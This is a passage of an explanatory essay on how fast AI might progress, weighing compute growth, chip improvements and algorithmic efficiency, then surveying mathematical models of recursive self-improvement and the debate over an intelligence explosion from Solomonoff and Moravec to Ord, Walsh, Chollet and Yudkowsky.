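The row for total spending is the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly figures, which come to about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, all at 2025 prices. The cost of a single leading training run has grown faster than that, because developers have used more chips at once and run them for longer.

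Multiplying the growth in training costs by the growth in performance per dollar gives a factor of about 5.2 a year, which agrees well with Epoch AI's estimate that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Better chips supplied the smaller part of that growth. Chips take four years to improve by as much as training compute grew in one.

The figure for algorithms is from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 benchmark results for 179 models into one capability score per model. The effects of better algorithms and more compute are difficult to separate because algorithms have improved as compute has grown, so the researchers compared models within three of Meta's Llama families. The larger and smaller models in a family share the same algorithms and data, so differences in score should come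 from compute alone. On average, ten times as much compute added about 0.39 points.

Leading models improved by about 0.30 points a year more than their growing compute could explain. Gaining 0.30 points from compute alone would take about six times as much compute, so Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given score falls about sixfold each year. The estimate is rough, since the Llama 2 family alone implies a fourfold reduction and the Llama 3.1 family alone a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from no reduction to 50-fold.

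Prices also suggest that chips have contributed less to AI progress than other factors have. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. If cheaper chips account for a factor of about 1.5, a factor of almost nine remains. This is the cost of using a model, not training it, so the remainder includes smaller models and lower profit margins as well as better algorithms.

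### Scale or algorithms

People with good access to the data disagree about which source of AI progress matters most. Epoch AI writes that AI progress is "dominated by scale", but Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and can see figures that outsiders have to estimate. He adds that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that were the most capable available, and that public estimates have typically been too high. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said much the same and added that many of the models used far fewer.

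These numbers are surprisingly small. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the largest models has grown about 10,000-fold since then, which would put it at about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations now. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than a thirtieth of that. Either Anthropic uses unusually little compute, or outsiders have overestimated the compute of recent models in general. If outsiders have overestimated it, algorithms must have improved faster than the sixfold estimate implies, since models reached the same scores with less compute.

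Ho and colleagues' numbers fall between the two positions. Leading models gained about 0.55 points a year, and algorithms supplied 0.30 of that, a little over half. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a rough guess of 60% to 80% for the share from algorithms. On balance, Kaplan's view seems closer to the truth, at least for the last few years.

Hardware still matters, because experiments with new algorithms use compute that is not counted in the final training run. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

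Some algorithms work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency by only 10% in a small training run but fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. If compute stopped growing, developers would also lose some of these algorithmic gains. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, given how AI companies probably measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

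### Ten years at these rates

Over ten years, doubling every two years gives a factor of 32, while sixfold growth every year gives about 60 million. A sceptic who extrapolates from transistors and an enthusiast who extrapolates from algorithms would therefore get results that differ by a factor of almost two million. The two results measure different things, and neither is a forecast.

Moore's law continued because engineers solved a different problem for each generation of chips. Keeping it going took more and more researchers, and transistors cannot shrink below the size of a few atoms. The industry's past success does not show that the next problem has a solution.

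The algorithmic trend is even less safe to extrapolate. It covers only a few years, and small differences in the yearly rate become enormous over a decade. The fourfold yearly rate from Llama 2 compounds to a factor of about one million over ten years, and the twentyfold rate from Llama 3.1 compounds to about ten trillion. The number of researchers and the compute available for experiments were also growing very fast during the trend, which might not have lasted without that growth.

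A factor of 60 million would mean that a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take fewer than 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> in 2036. By a common rule of thumb, that is enough to train a network the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on about two billion fragments of words. Perhaps a network like that could match the leading models of 2026, but someone would have to explain how, and extrapolating an exponential trend doesn't provide that explanation.

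### Exponential inputs and steady gains

A better argument for sceptics than the end of Moore's law is that, in many fields, inputs have to grow exponentially to produce steady gains. The Princeton post gives computer chess as an example. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them. From the 1980s on, the ratings of chess programs rose in an almost straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the performance of the algorithms grew exponentially.

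The post's author then supposes that designing machines is like chess, so that a machine's rate of progress in design depends on the logarithm of its intelligence. A machine a thousand times as intelligent as some starting point would then make progress only three times as fast as one ten times as intelligent. Self-improvement would continue, but growth would be barely faster than linear. The author, who has studied the mathematics of computational difficulty, finds this very plausible but admits that nobody can know for sure.

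AI shows the same pattern as chess. Ho and colleagues find that capability scores rise in a straight line when compute grows exponentially, and Epoch AI's index has risen steadily while training compute grew fivefold a year. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues, as part of a longer case against fast takeoff, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. Naam still expects AI to advance faster than nearly any other technology. Steady gains in score can also mean large practical gains. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, a gain of 0.55 points a year corresponds to a time horizon that doubles about every five months.

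The argument matters most when spending stops growing, as it eventually must. Anthropic was spending almost $40 billion a year on compute in late 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year. Three more years of that growth would bring it to about $2.5 trillion a year, and a fourth to about $10 trillion, roughly a third of US economic output. Leading training runs also can't keep growing fivefold a year while the computing power of new chips grows only 2.5-fold, because a single run would eventually need every chip in the world. Epoch AI expects the growth in training compute and costs to last through 2030, which would leave only a few more years of growth.

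Ho and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of what would happen then. In the table, "today's pace" means that training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms add 0.30 points:

| Scenario | Points gained per year | Share of today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Everything continues | 0.57 | 100% |
| Chips stop improving, spending and algorithms continue | 0.51 | 89% |
| Spending stops growing, chips and algorithms continue | 0.36 | 64% |
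| Training compute stops growing, algorithms continue | 0.30 | 52% |
| Only chips improve | 0.07 | 12% |

The third and fourth rows are probably too high because they assume that algorithms would improve as fast as before. With flat spending, researchers' compute for experiments would grow only as fast as chips improved, and with flat compute it would not grow at all. Flat spending could therefore slow AI by more than a third, which is a serious problem for anyone who simply extends the trends of the early 2020s. Someone who expects a fast takeoff can reply that AI would by then be doing the research on algorithms, and much more of it than people did. The sceptics' point does not refute this, but the extra research would have to make up for the lost growth in compute before it could speed up progress.

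### Neither a minimum nor a maximum

Moore's law does not cap the growth of AI. Training compute has grown fivefold a year while transistor counts grew by about 40%, and algorithms have improved faster still. The estimate above suggests that even if chips stopped improving, progress would slow by only about a tenth at first. The slowdown would grow later, when developers could no longer make up for it with larger budgets.

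Moore's law doesn't set a minimum pace for AI progress either. The trend in chips may end, and even if it continues, it guarantees little progress in AI. If spending stayed flat and there were no new algorithms, chips improving at their 2023 to 2025 rate would take more than eight years to deliver the gains that leading models now make in one.

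## The view that self-improvement can outrun any fixed exponential

People did almost all the research behind the exponential trends in computing, and people think no faster today than they did in 1965. AIs doing this research would not have that limit. Each improvement they made could make them faster or more numerous, so progress need not stay at the pace human researchers set.

### Calendar time and researchers' time

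The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) gives a simple version of the argument in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. Suppose that computing speed has doubled every 18 months, as in the popular version of Moore's law, though the argument works for any steady trend. Each doubling may take 18 months of calendar time or 18 months of researchers' work. Human brains run at a constant speed, so 18 months of work have always taken 18 months, and past data fit both hypotheses equally well. Their predictions differ only if the researchers speed up, for example because they are programs running on the chips they design. Yudkowsky prefers to measure in researchers' time, since chips improve because of research rather than the passage of time.

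This argument is a convincing reason not to treat the old trend as a limit, but it is much weaker as a forecast. Yudkowsky's scenario avoids the wait for new chip factories only by assuming that robots speed up along with the researchers. He admits it is not "the tiniest bit realistic". The number of human researchers also kept rising. If each doubling took more hours of work than the last, progress measured in researchers' time was already slower than exponential.

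One objection is that chip engineers have used computers for decades, so the trend already includes any feedback. Yudkowsky thinks this feedback is small. He guesses that if Intel's engineers in 2008 had been given the computers of 2018, the next doubling would have taken perhaps 17 months instead of 18, because computing power was not what held them back. One of his readers disagreed, arguing that designing a modern chip takes simulations that older hardware could not run. Neither had figures from inside Intel. But if the engineers themselves ran on the chips, hardware from six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast.

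AI research seems to be moving from weak feedback towards strong feedback. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

### Solomonoff's model

The schedule in which each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last also appears in a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky, which Chalmers quotes. From the day AI matches human researchers, the doublings take

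2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

After each doubling, the time left until the end of year four equals the time that doubling took. After ten doublings, the machines are about a thousand times as fast, and 34 hours are left for all the remaining doublings.

The original model is more gradual. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, not two, and he modelled the number of researchers rather than their speed. Each year people spend a fixed sum on artificial computer scientists, who join the human ones. Two equations describe what happens:

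- dc/dt = Rx. The research community, c, grows by the yearly budget, R, times the computing power that a dollar buys, x.
- d(ln x)/dt = kc. The percentage rate at which x improves is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set k so that a community of the original size would double x every four years.

If the community never grew, the equation for x would give an ordinary exponential. When the equations are combined, c becomes infinite at a finite date for any budget above zero. If the first year's budget buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has, that date is about four and a half years away. With a tenth of that budget it is 11 years away, and with a hundredth it is about 21. Cutting the budget by 99% makes the wait less than five times as long, because falling costs make up for most of the missing money.

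Most of the growth comes very late. With the middle budget, the community takes more than five years to double and almost ten years to grow tenfold, but it reaches a hundred times its original size about six weeks before its size would become infinite. By then the cost of computing would be halving every two weeks, and it is hard to see how any chip factory could keep up.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, but he still thought hundredfold growth in those 11 years very likely. He said the weakest assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. The past fall in cost had required a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and for those not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

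### How weak the speed-up can be

The roboticist Hans Moravec tried to find out how much of that assumption the argument needs. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he supposed that computing speed depends on a stock of knowledge, and that each new unit of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed, speed in the model reaches infinity in a finite time.

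Moravec thought the multiplying assumption "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He weakened it and found, to his surprise, that growth was still singular when speed rose only as the square of knowledge. He noted that this would happen if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge.

Under the square rule, the tenth unit of knowledge makes computers 23% faster, the hundredth 2% and the thousandth 0.2%. If the first unit takes two years to discover, the next three take 6 months, 11 weeks and 6 weeks, and later units take even less time. The total time never exceeds 3.3 years, however many units are discovered.

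When speed rises only in direct proportion to knowledge, successive units of knowledge take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. These times shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their sum has no limit, and growth is merely exponential. Even so, the first million units would take less than 29 years.

### The growth equation

Most recent models of self-improvement use one equation:

dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>

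Here A is a measure of the AI's capability, k is a constant and r is the strength of the feedback. Doubling A multiplies the rate of progress by 2<sup>r</sup>. The next doubling has to cover twice as much ground, so it takes 2<sup>1−r</sup> times as long as the one before. The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes a year:

| r | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) | Infinity after |
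|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | twice as long as the last | 1,023 years | never |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 75 years | never |
| 1 | equally long | 10 years | never |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times as long | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 2 | half as long | just under 2 years | 2 years |

Growth is linear when r = 0, exponential when r = 1, and faster than linear but slower than exponential for values in between. Yudkowsky's 2, 1, ½ schedule has r = 2.

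Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, used algebra software to work out that any value of r above 1 leads to an infinity. But as r approaches 1 from above, the infinity moves further into the future without limit. With r = 1.01 and a first doubling of one year, the infinity is 145 years away, and a thousandfold gain takes 9.7 years. With r = 0.99 there is no infinity, and the same gain takes 10.3 years. So although the mathematics changes sharply at r = 1, people living through the first decade of either case probably wouldn't notice whether r was above or below 1.

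### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

To find out what r might be for AI research, modellers usually start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

For AI, A is usually algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The other two symbols are drags on progress:

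- **Duplicated effort (λ, at most 1).** Twice as many researchers working at once make less than twice as much progress, because they repeat each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, doubling the researchers speeds up progress only 1.52-fold.
- **Harder ideas (β, above 0).** Researchers find the easy improvements first. If β is 0.4, then after efficiency has doubled, the same researchers improve it at a percentage rate 24% lower than before.

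Solomonoff suspected that duplicated effort would matter less for AI. In an afterthought to his paper, he argued that parts of one large machine could share everything they knew, whereas human scientists have to put their ideas into words, so a machine n times as large might do much more than n times as much science. Jones's equation could represent this with a λ above 1, but modellers generally don't assume a value that high.

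With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β. That is below 1, so progress is slower than exponential. Exponential progress requires a growing workforce, and one can read off how fast it must grow by dividing both sides of the equation by A:

growth rate of A = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>−β</sup>

The growth rate stays constant only if L<sup>λ</sup> rises exactly as fast as A<sup>β</sup>. Each doubling of the workforce then supports λ/β doublings of efficiency. When the workforce grows exponentially, cumulative research effort doubles as often as the workforce does. So λ/β is also the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

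Now replace the human researchers with AI:

1. The amount of AI labour is the computing power devoted to research, C, times the efficiency of the AI: L = CA. If the AI becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.
2. Putting CA in place of L gives dA/dt = δ(CA)<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>.
3. Collecting the powers of A gives dA/dt = δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>.
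4. If C stays fixed, this is the growth equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β.
5. So r is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, or in other words when returns to research, λ/β, are above 1.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, returns to research are 1.5. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 1.52. New ideas also become harder to find, which lowers the rate by 24%, for a net rise of 15%. Each doubling therefore takes 13% less time than the last. With the two values swapped, returns are 0.67 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

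Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the same reasoning without the algebra. If doubling the input more than doubles the output, more than twice as many researchers work on the next doubling, so it comes sooner. Published estimates of the returns to AI research fall both above and below 1.

Returns to research determine whether the loop speeds up, and the difference between λ and β determines how sharply. If λ were 0.9 and β were 0.6, returns would still be 1.5, but each doubling would take 19% less time than the last, rather than 13%.

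### A weak link in the loop

Step 1 of the derivation assumes that better algorithms turn fully into more research labour. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption and treat the loop as a chain in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. The product of these elasticities is the strength of the loop. Past discoveries also affect how hard the next ones are, with an elasticity of 1 − β in Jones's equation. Progress speeds up by itself only if the sum of this elasticity and the strength of the loop exceeds 1.

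In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the sum is 1.2, with 0.6 from the effect of past discoveries and 0.6 from the loop. Suppose instead that 1% better algorithms add only 0.5% to useful research labour, perhaps because the gains don't carry over to the skills that research needs. The loop then adds only 0.3, the sum falls to 0.9, and the acceleration disappears even though AI still does all the research.

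Cunningham and colleagues therefore reject Good's statement that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Even with full automation, the feedback loop may be too weak to cause one. Its strength can also change, for instance if AI researchers run short of data or of computing power for experiments, so a self-sustaining acceleration could start and then stop.

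The derivation may also understate the possibilities. Ord points out that a model in which A stands for efficiency describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence, because the AI researchers become more numerous but never more able. Since they could also work on becoming more able, Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound on what might happen. Yudkowsky considers more able minds the more interesting case. A chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of a human's, but a chimpanzee can't do in four years what a person does in one.

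### Fast progress with returns below 1

Even if returns to research are below 1, progress could be very fast for a while. Forethought notes that automating research would speed up progress sharply at first, and that a weak feedback loop would slow it again only afterwards. The initial jump could be large, since thousands of people work on leading AI systems and GovAI estimates that automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

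With the unfavourable values, λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, multiplying the research workforce by a thousand with AI would immediately make progress about 16 times as fast, because 1,000<sup>0.4</sup> is about 16. Progress would then slow, but if algorithmic efficiency had been growing sixfold a year, it would still gain a factor of a thousand in about six months instead of almost four years. Progress would not slow to its original pace until efficiency had risen about a millionfold.

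This is probably too generous, because researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking, and the number of chips has not changed. A thousand times as many researchers sharing the same chips for experiments might work far less than 16 times as fast. But the slowdown caused by harder ideas would not by itself prevent a fast takeoff. Ord gives a simpler example: if AI sped up research by a constant factor of ten, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate, with no change in the shape of the curve.

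### Super-exponential growth without an infinity

The equation with A<sup>r</sup> cannot produce growth that is faster than exponential but always stays finite. Growth is exponential at r = 1, and at any higher value it reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord argues that this limitation is a by-product of the formula, which modellers chose largely for convenience.

He considers any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A), where f is the rate of progress at each level of capability A. Growth is super-exponential if the percentage growth rate, f(A)/A, rises without limit. A small step dA takes time dA/f(A), so the time to climb from the starting level to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) over that range. If this integral is finite, growth is also singular.

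If A grows at a rate of A log A, its growth is faster than exponential. The percentage growth rate is log A, which has no upper limit and itself grows exponentially, so A grows doubly exponentially. If the logarithm doubles every year and A starts at 2, the yearly values are 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then about 4.3 billion. After ten years A has 309 digits. A never becomes infinite in finite time, though, because successive doublings take times that shrink roughly like 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, and those have no finite sum.

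This equation could describe a real research community. If there are A AI researchers, and each one's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of A because they learn a little from each other's work, then total progress is proportional to A log A. Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation for a similar reason. Despite his association with the word "singularity", he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

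Growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time is close to singular growth. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm in his model makes growth singular again. Duplicated effort or harder ideas could just as easily slow growth to an exponential or below. Ord would regard this middle ground as little more than an interesting footnote if progress were continuous, but it becomes much more important once the model allows for the time each improvement takes.

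### Generation time

AI self-improvement happens in steps, because each successor has to be designed, trained and put to work before its research can contribute anything. Loudspeaker feedback also grows in steps, because the sound takes time to reach the microphone, about a tenth of a second if it is 30 metres away. Those steps are usually so short that we hear smooth growth, but in AI development they can last months or years.

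Ord therefore models self-improvement as a series of rounds, each of which adds a finite amount to A. However fast these additions grow, A is still finite after any finite number of rounds. It can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many rounds are completed before then. Whether that happens depends on the generation time, which is how long each round takes. Ord takes the term from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, where it means the time from one infection or fission to the next.

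His theorem states that growth is singular if and only if two conditions both hold:

- **The times of successive rounds add up to a finite total.** Rounds of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, halving each time, fit into 24 months. Rounds of 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, where the nth takes 12/n months, eventually exceed any total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
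- **Capability grows without bound as the rounds continue.** Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on fail this test, even if infinitely many rounds fit into an afternoon. Adding the same fixed amount in every round is enough to meet the condition.

Capability passes every level before a fixed date if the times taken by successive rounds of self-improvement add up to a finite total and capability grows without limit over those rounds. Without a finite total, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date. Without unlimited growth, even infinitely many rounds leave capability below some ceiling. Chalmers gives an example that meets both conditions, in which each machine takes half as long to design as the last and is 10% more intelligent.

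Greatly exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme loops. Suppose that A starts at 1 and the first round takes a year in both. In one loop, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2<sup>A</sup>. After four rounds, which take 25 months, A has 620 digits, but growth is not singular, because the round times have no finite sum. In the other loop, the nth round takes 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> years and adds only 1/n to A. That loop is singular, but A takes about 100 years to become infinite and is only about 70 after 50 years.

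Whether growth is singular therefore has little to do with how fast it is. Over the next few decades, the singular loop is much less worrying because it grows more slowly.

### A minimum generation time

Generation times are very unlikely to shrink to zero. Forethought estimated in 2025 that training a new leading model takes about three months. New chip technology takes many months to reach factories and then customers, and new factories take years to build. AI might shorten all these delays, but it probably won't eliminate them.

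Some self-improvement loops are already much shorter. A scaffold is the software that connects a model to tools and gives it instructions, and an AI agent can rewrite its own in seconds. But Ord expects such a loop to run out of improvements quickly if the model inside the scaffold stays the same.

If every round of self-improvement takes at least a month, at most 12 rounds fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so singular growth is impossible. But if each round doubles capability, 12 rounds still bring a 4,096-fold gain. If each round instead brings as much algorithmic progress as developers now make in a year, one year brings 12 years' worth. A minimum time per round therefore does not rule out a fast takeoff, which needs only a large finite gain within about a year.

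Growth can stay super-exponential even with a fixed generation time if each round multiplies capability by more than the last. If yearly rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 8 and so on, the tenth round contains ten doublings, or one about every five weeks. The doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays at a year, so a falling doubling time is not evidence of singular growth.

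Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar limit from a different model, in which each improvement makes research better after a fixed delay. The model has a reproduction number, as an epidemic does. If it is 1.5, a small extra improvement today leads to about 1.5 times as much extra improvement by the end of a development cycle, provided research is fast enough. This number equals the returns to research if improvement is measured in doublings of efficiency and research follows the equation above.

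In Burtsev's basic model, adding researchers or money speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. However much a developer adds, a small head start can grow each cycle by at most a factor equal to the reproduction number. If that number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the head start could grow about 2.25-fold in a year. Faster growth would require a shorter cycle or stronger feedback. Burtsev also shows that several laboratories with reproduction numbers below 1 can together form a self-amplifying system if they learn enough from one another.

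### From human speed to machine speed

A lower limit on generation time suggests an explosion in several phases, which Ord numbers from 0 to 3. For example, suppose capability starts at 1, doubles with each generation, and has a ceiling of one million. Human researchers initially need 12 months per generation. AI then takes over more of the work, and each generation takes 25% less time than the last until generation time reaches a minimum of one month.

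| Phase | Length of a round | Months | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Human-speed exponential | 12 months | before month 0 | doubles every year |
| 1. Speeding up | falls from 12 months to about 1 | 0 to 44 | rises from 1 to 512 |
| 2. Machine-speed exponential | 1 month | 44 to 55 | rises from 512 to about 500,000 |
| 3. Levelling off | 1 month, with smaller and smaller gains | from 55 | approaches one million |

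Only phase 1 is super-exponential, but most of the growth happens in phase 2, which is an ordinary exponential with a short doubling time. Capability rises almost a thousandfold in those 11 months, a gain that would have taken about ten years at the human pace. Forethought considers an even faster pace possible in theory, about 100 times that of recent years.

The numbers in the table are only an illustration. Ord does not predict how short the rounds could become or how high the ceiling is, and he lists several kinds of ceiling that might stop the climb early. If the ceiling in the example were 1,000 instead of one million, growth would level off almost as soon as the machine-speed phase began. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 paper on how AI might pass from human level to superintelligence, also predicts that growth of this kind will bend into an S-curve, long before the date at which the equation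 would reach infinity.

People watching capability rise could easily misread phase 1. In month 44, someone who assumed that the rounds would keep getting 25% shorter would predict infinite capability in month 48, when it would be about 4,000. Ord concludes more generally that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the strength of the feedback may change later. Returns above 1 today are some evidence for an explosion, but how far the generation time can still fall also matters. Ord therefore suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

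## The view that each advance makes the next one harder

Most models of self-improvement already assume that research gets harder as it progresses. Many sceptics think this effect is strong enough to prevent an intelligence explosion. The argument is older than language models, and its supporters have drawn on brain science, the history of science and, most recently, the practice of training AI.

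### Allen's complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen and a colleague, Mark Greaves, published an essay against Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. That software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from copying a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Allen expected none of these approaches to succeed by 2045.

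Allen argued that a "complexity brake" slows scientific progress. As scientists go deeper into a natural system such as the brain, they need more and more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated, so each further step takes more work. Allen thought the same brake acts on AI research.

Within days, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in the 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. One argument is that the brain's design has to fit into the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information. This is a good answer to the claim that the brain's complexity is unlimited, but a design that short can still be very hard to understand.

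AI Impacts makes the simpler objection that Allen says progress is slow and there is a long way to go, but measures neither. Without both measurements, nobody can tell whether AI will arrive before or after 2045.

Developers later built AI more or less from scratch, although Allen had thought that AI research was far from managing this and unlikely to speed up. They needed neither the brain scans that Kurzweil had expected nor a full understanding of their own models. So the complexity brake may well slow understanding more than it slows engineering.

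### Walsh's halving gains and Yampolskiy's reply

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but without runaway growth. In his experience, AI research makes easy progress at first and then becomes very difficult. Even a system that improves itself infinitely many times may face a limit. If each gain is half the last, Walsh wrote, the system will never more than double its intelligence.

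Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that shrinking gains can also add up without limit. The standard example is the harmonic series, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which eventually passes any number. The table compares Walsh's series with half the harmonic series, so that both begin with the same gain:

| Improvements so far | Level if each gain is half the last | Level if the gains are ½, ¼, ⅙, ⅛ and so on |
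|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.999 | 2.46 |
| 1,000 | just under 2 | 4.74 |
| 1 million | just under 2 | 8.20 |

Yampolskiy is right about the mathematics, but the harmonic series gives little support for a fast takeoff. At one improvement a month, the system in the last column would need about 83,000 years to reach 8.2 times its original level.

Walsh's example also has a gap, because he gives no reason to expect the first gain to be small. When each gain is half the previous one, the total gain can't exceed twice the first. If the first gain is half the starting level, the system never quite doubles that level. But if automating AI research made the first gain a hundred times the starting level, the system could end up at about 200 times that level.

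Yampolskiy's other, more important reply is that the system's later discoveries may become more valuable as it improves, because a better researcher is looking for them. This is the feedback Good had in mind. Yampolskiy concludes that it is just as possible that returns won't diminish, but he offers no evidence for those odds. In earlier work, which he quotes in the same paper, he predicted that diminishing returns would set in quickly.

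Walsh also argues that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it, and both men take this argument more seriously. By 2016 deep learning had transformed speech recognition, but better speech recognition had done nothing to improve deep learning, which people had improved themselves. The argument was strong at the time, but it is much weaker now that AI does part of the research.

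### Chollet's model of science

In *The Singularity is not coming*, François Chollet (2012) argues that scientific discoveries become exponentially harder to make, so that exponentially growing resources are just enough to keep progress steady. He notes that the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, then grew roughly tenfold in 50 years, while their computers improved exponentially. Yet in his judgement, physics advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than it had in the previous 50 years.

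To illustrate this, Chollet simulated a new field with 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random impact and takes a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 points of effort each and choose the discoveries that give them the greatest total impact. On average, the first researcher's total impact is 801, the second's is 310 and the third's is 246. Chollet interprets this decline as exponential.

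They don't really fit one. In an exponential decline, each researcher would lose the same share, but here the second scores 61% less than the first, and the third only 21% less than the second. A square-root rule fits much better. If total impact grows with the square root of total effort and the first researcher scores 801, the next two should score 332 and 255. (One can derive this rule from the set-up of the simulation. It holds until about two-thirds of the available impact is gone.)

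Under a square-root rule, four times the effort brings twice the impact. Exponentially growing effort therefore still brings exponential progress until the field starts to run out of discoveries, though progress takes twice as long to double as effort does.

Chollet next imagines an AI that rewrites its own code after every discovery. It works faster the more it has learned, but each discovery is worth less than the last by a fixed factor. Its knowledge and speed therefore approach a ceiling while new discoveries keep losing value, so progress falls towards zero. This is in effect Walsh's example with a faster researcher, and it needs the same assumption about shrinking gains, an assumption that Chollet's own simulation doesn't support. Chollet also allows that progress could be exponential at the start if enough big discoveries remain. A fast takeoff would need only such a period, provided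 it went far enough.

He told readers to treat the model as something from a random blog, but the objection has lasted. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) names Chollet among the critics who expect diminishing returns or other constraints to prevent an intelligence explosion.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

Chollet returned to the subject in 2017 with *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, which added a theory of intelligence to the argument about science. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage that December in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he had founded under an earlier name.

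Chollet denies that general intelligence exists. He argues that an octopus is specialised in being an octopus and a human in being human, and that by the "No Free Lunch" theorem no method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the theorem covers possible worlds in which the past is no guide to the future, and that we do not live in one. In an orderly world, some methods are more general than others. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who always gives heads a 73% chance will do well only with a coin that has roughly that bias. Someone who uses Laplace's rule, and sets the chance of heads at (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2), will learn the bias of any coin. A person can also notice that heads and tails are alternating, a pattern that Laplace's rule cannot detect. Yudkowsky clearly has the stronger argument, but it shows only that more general minds are possible,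 not that AI could build them quickly.

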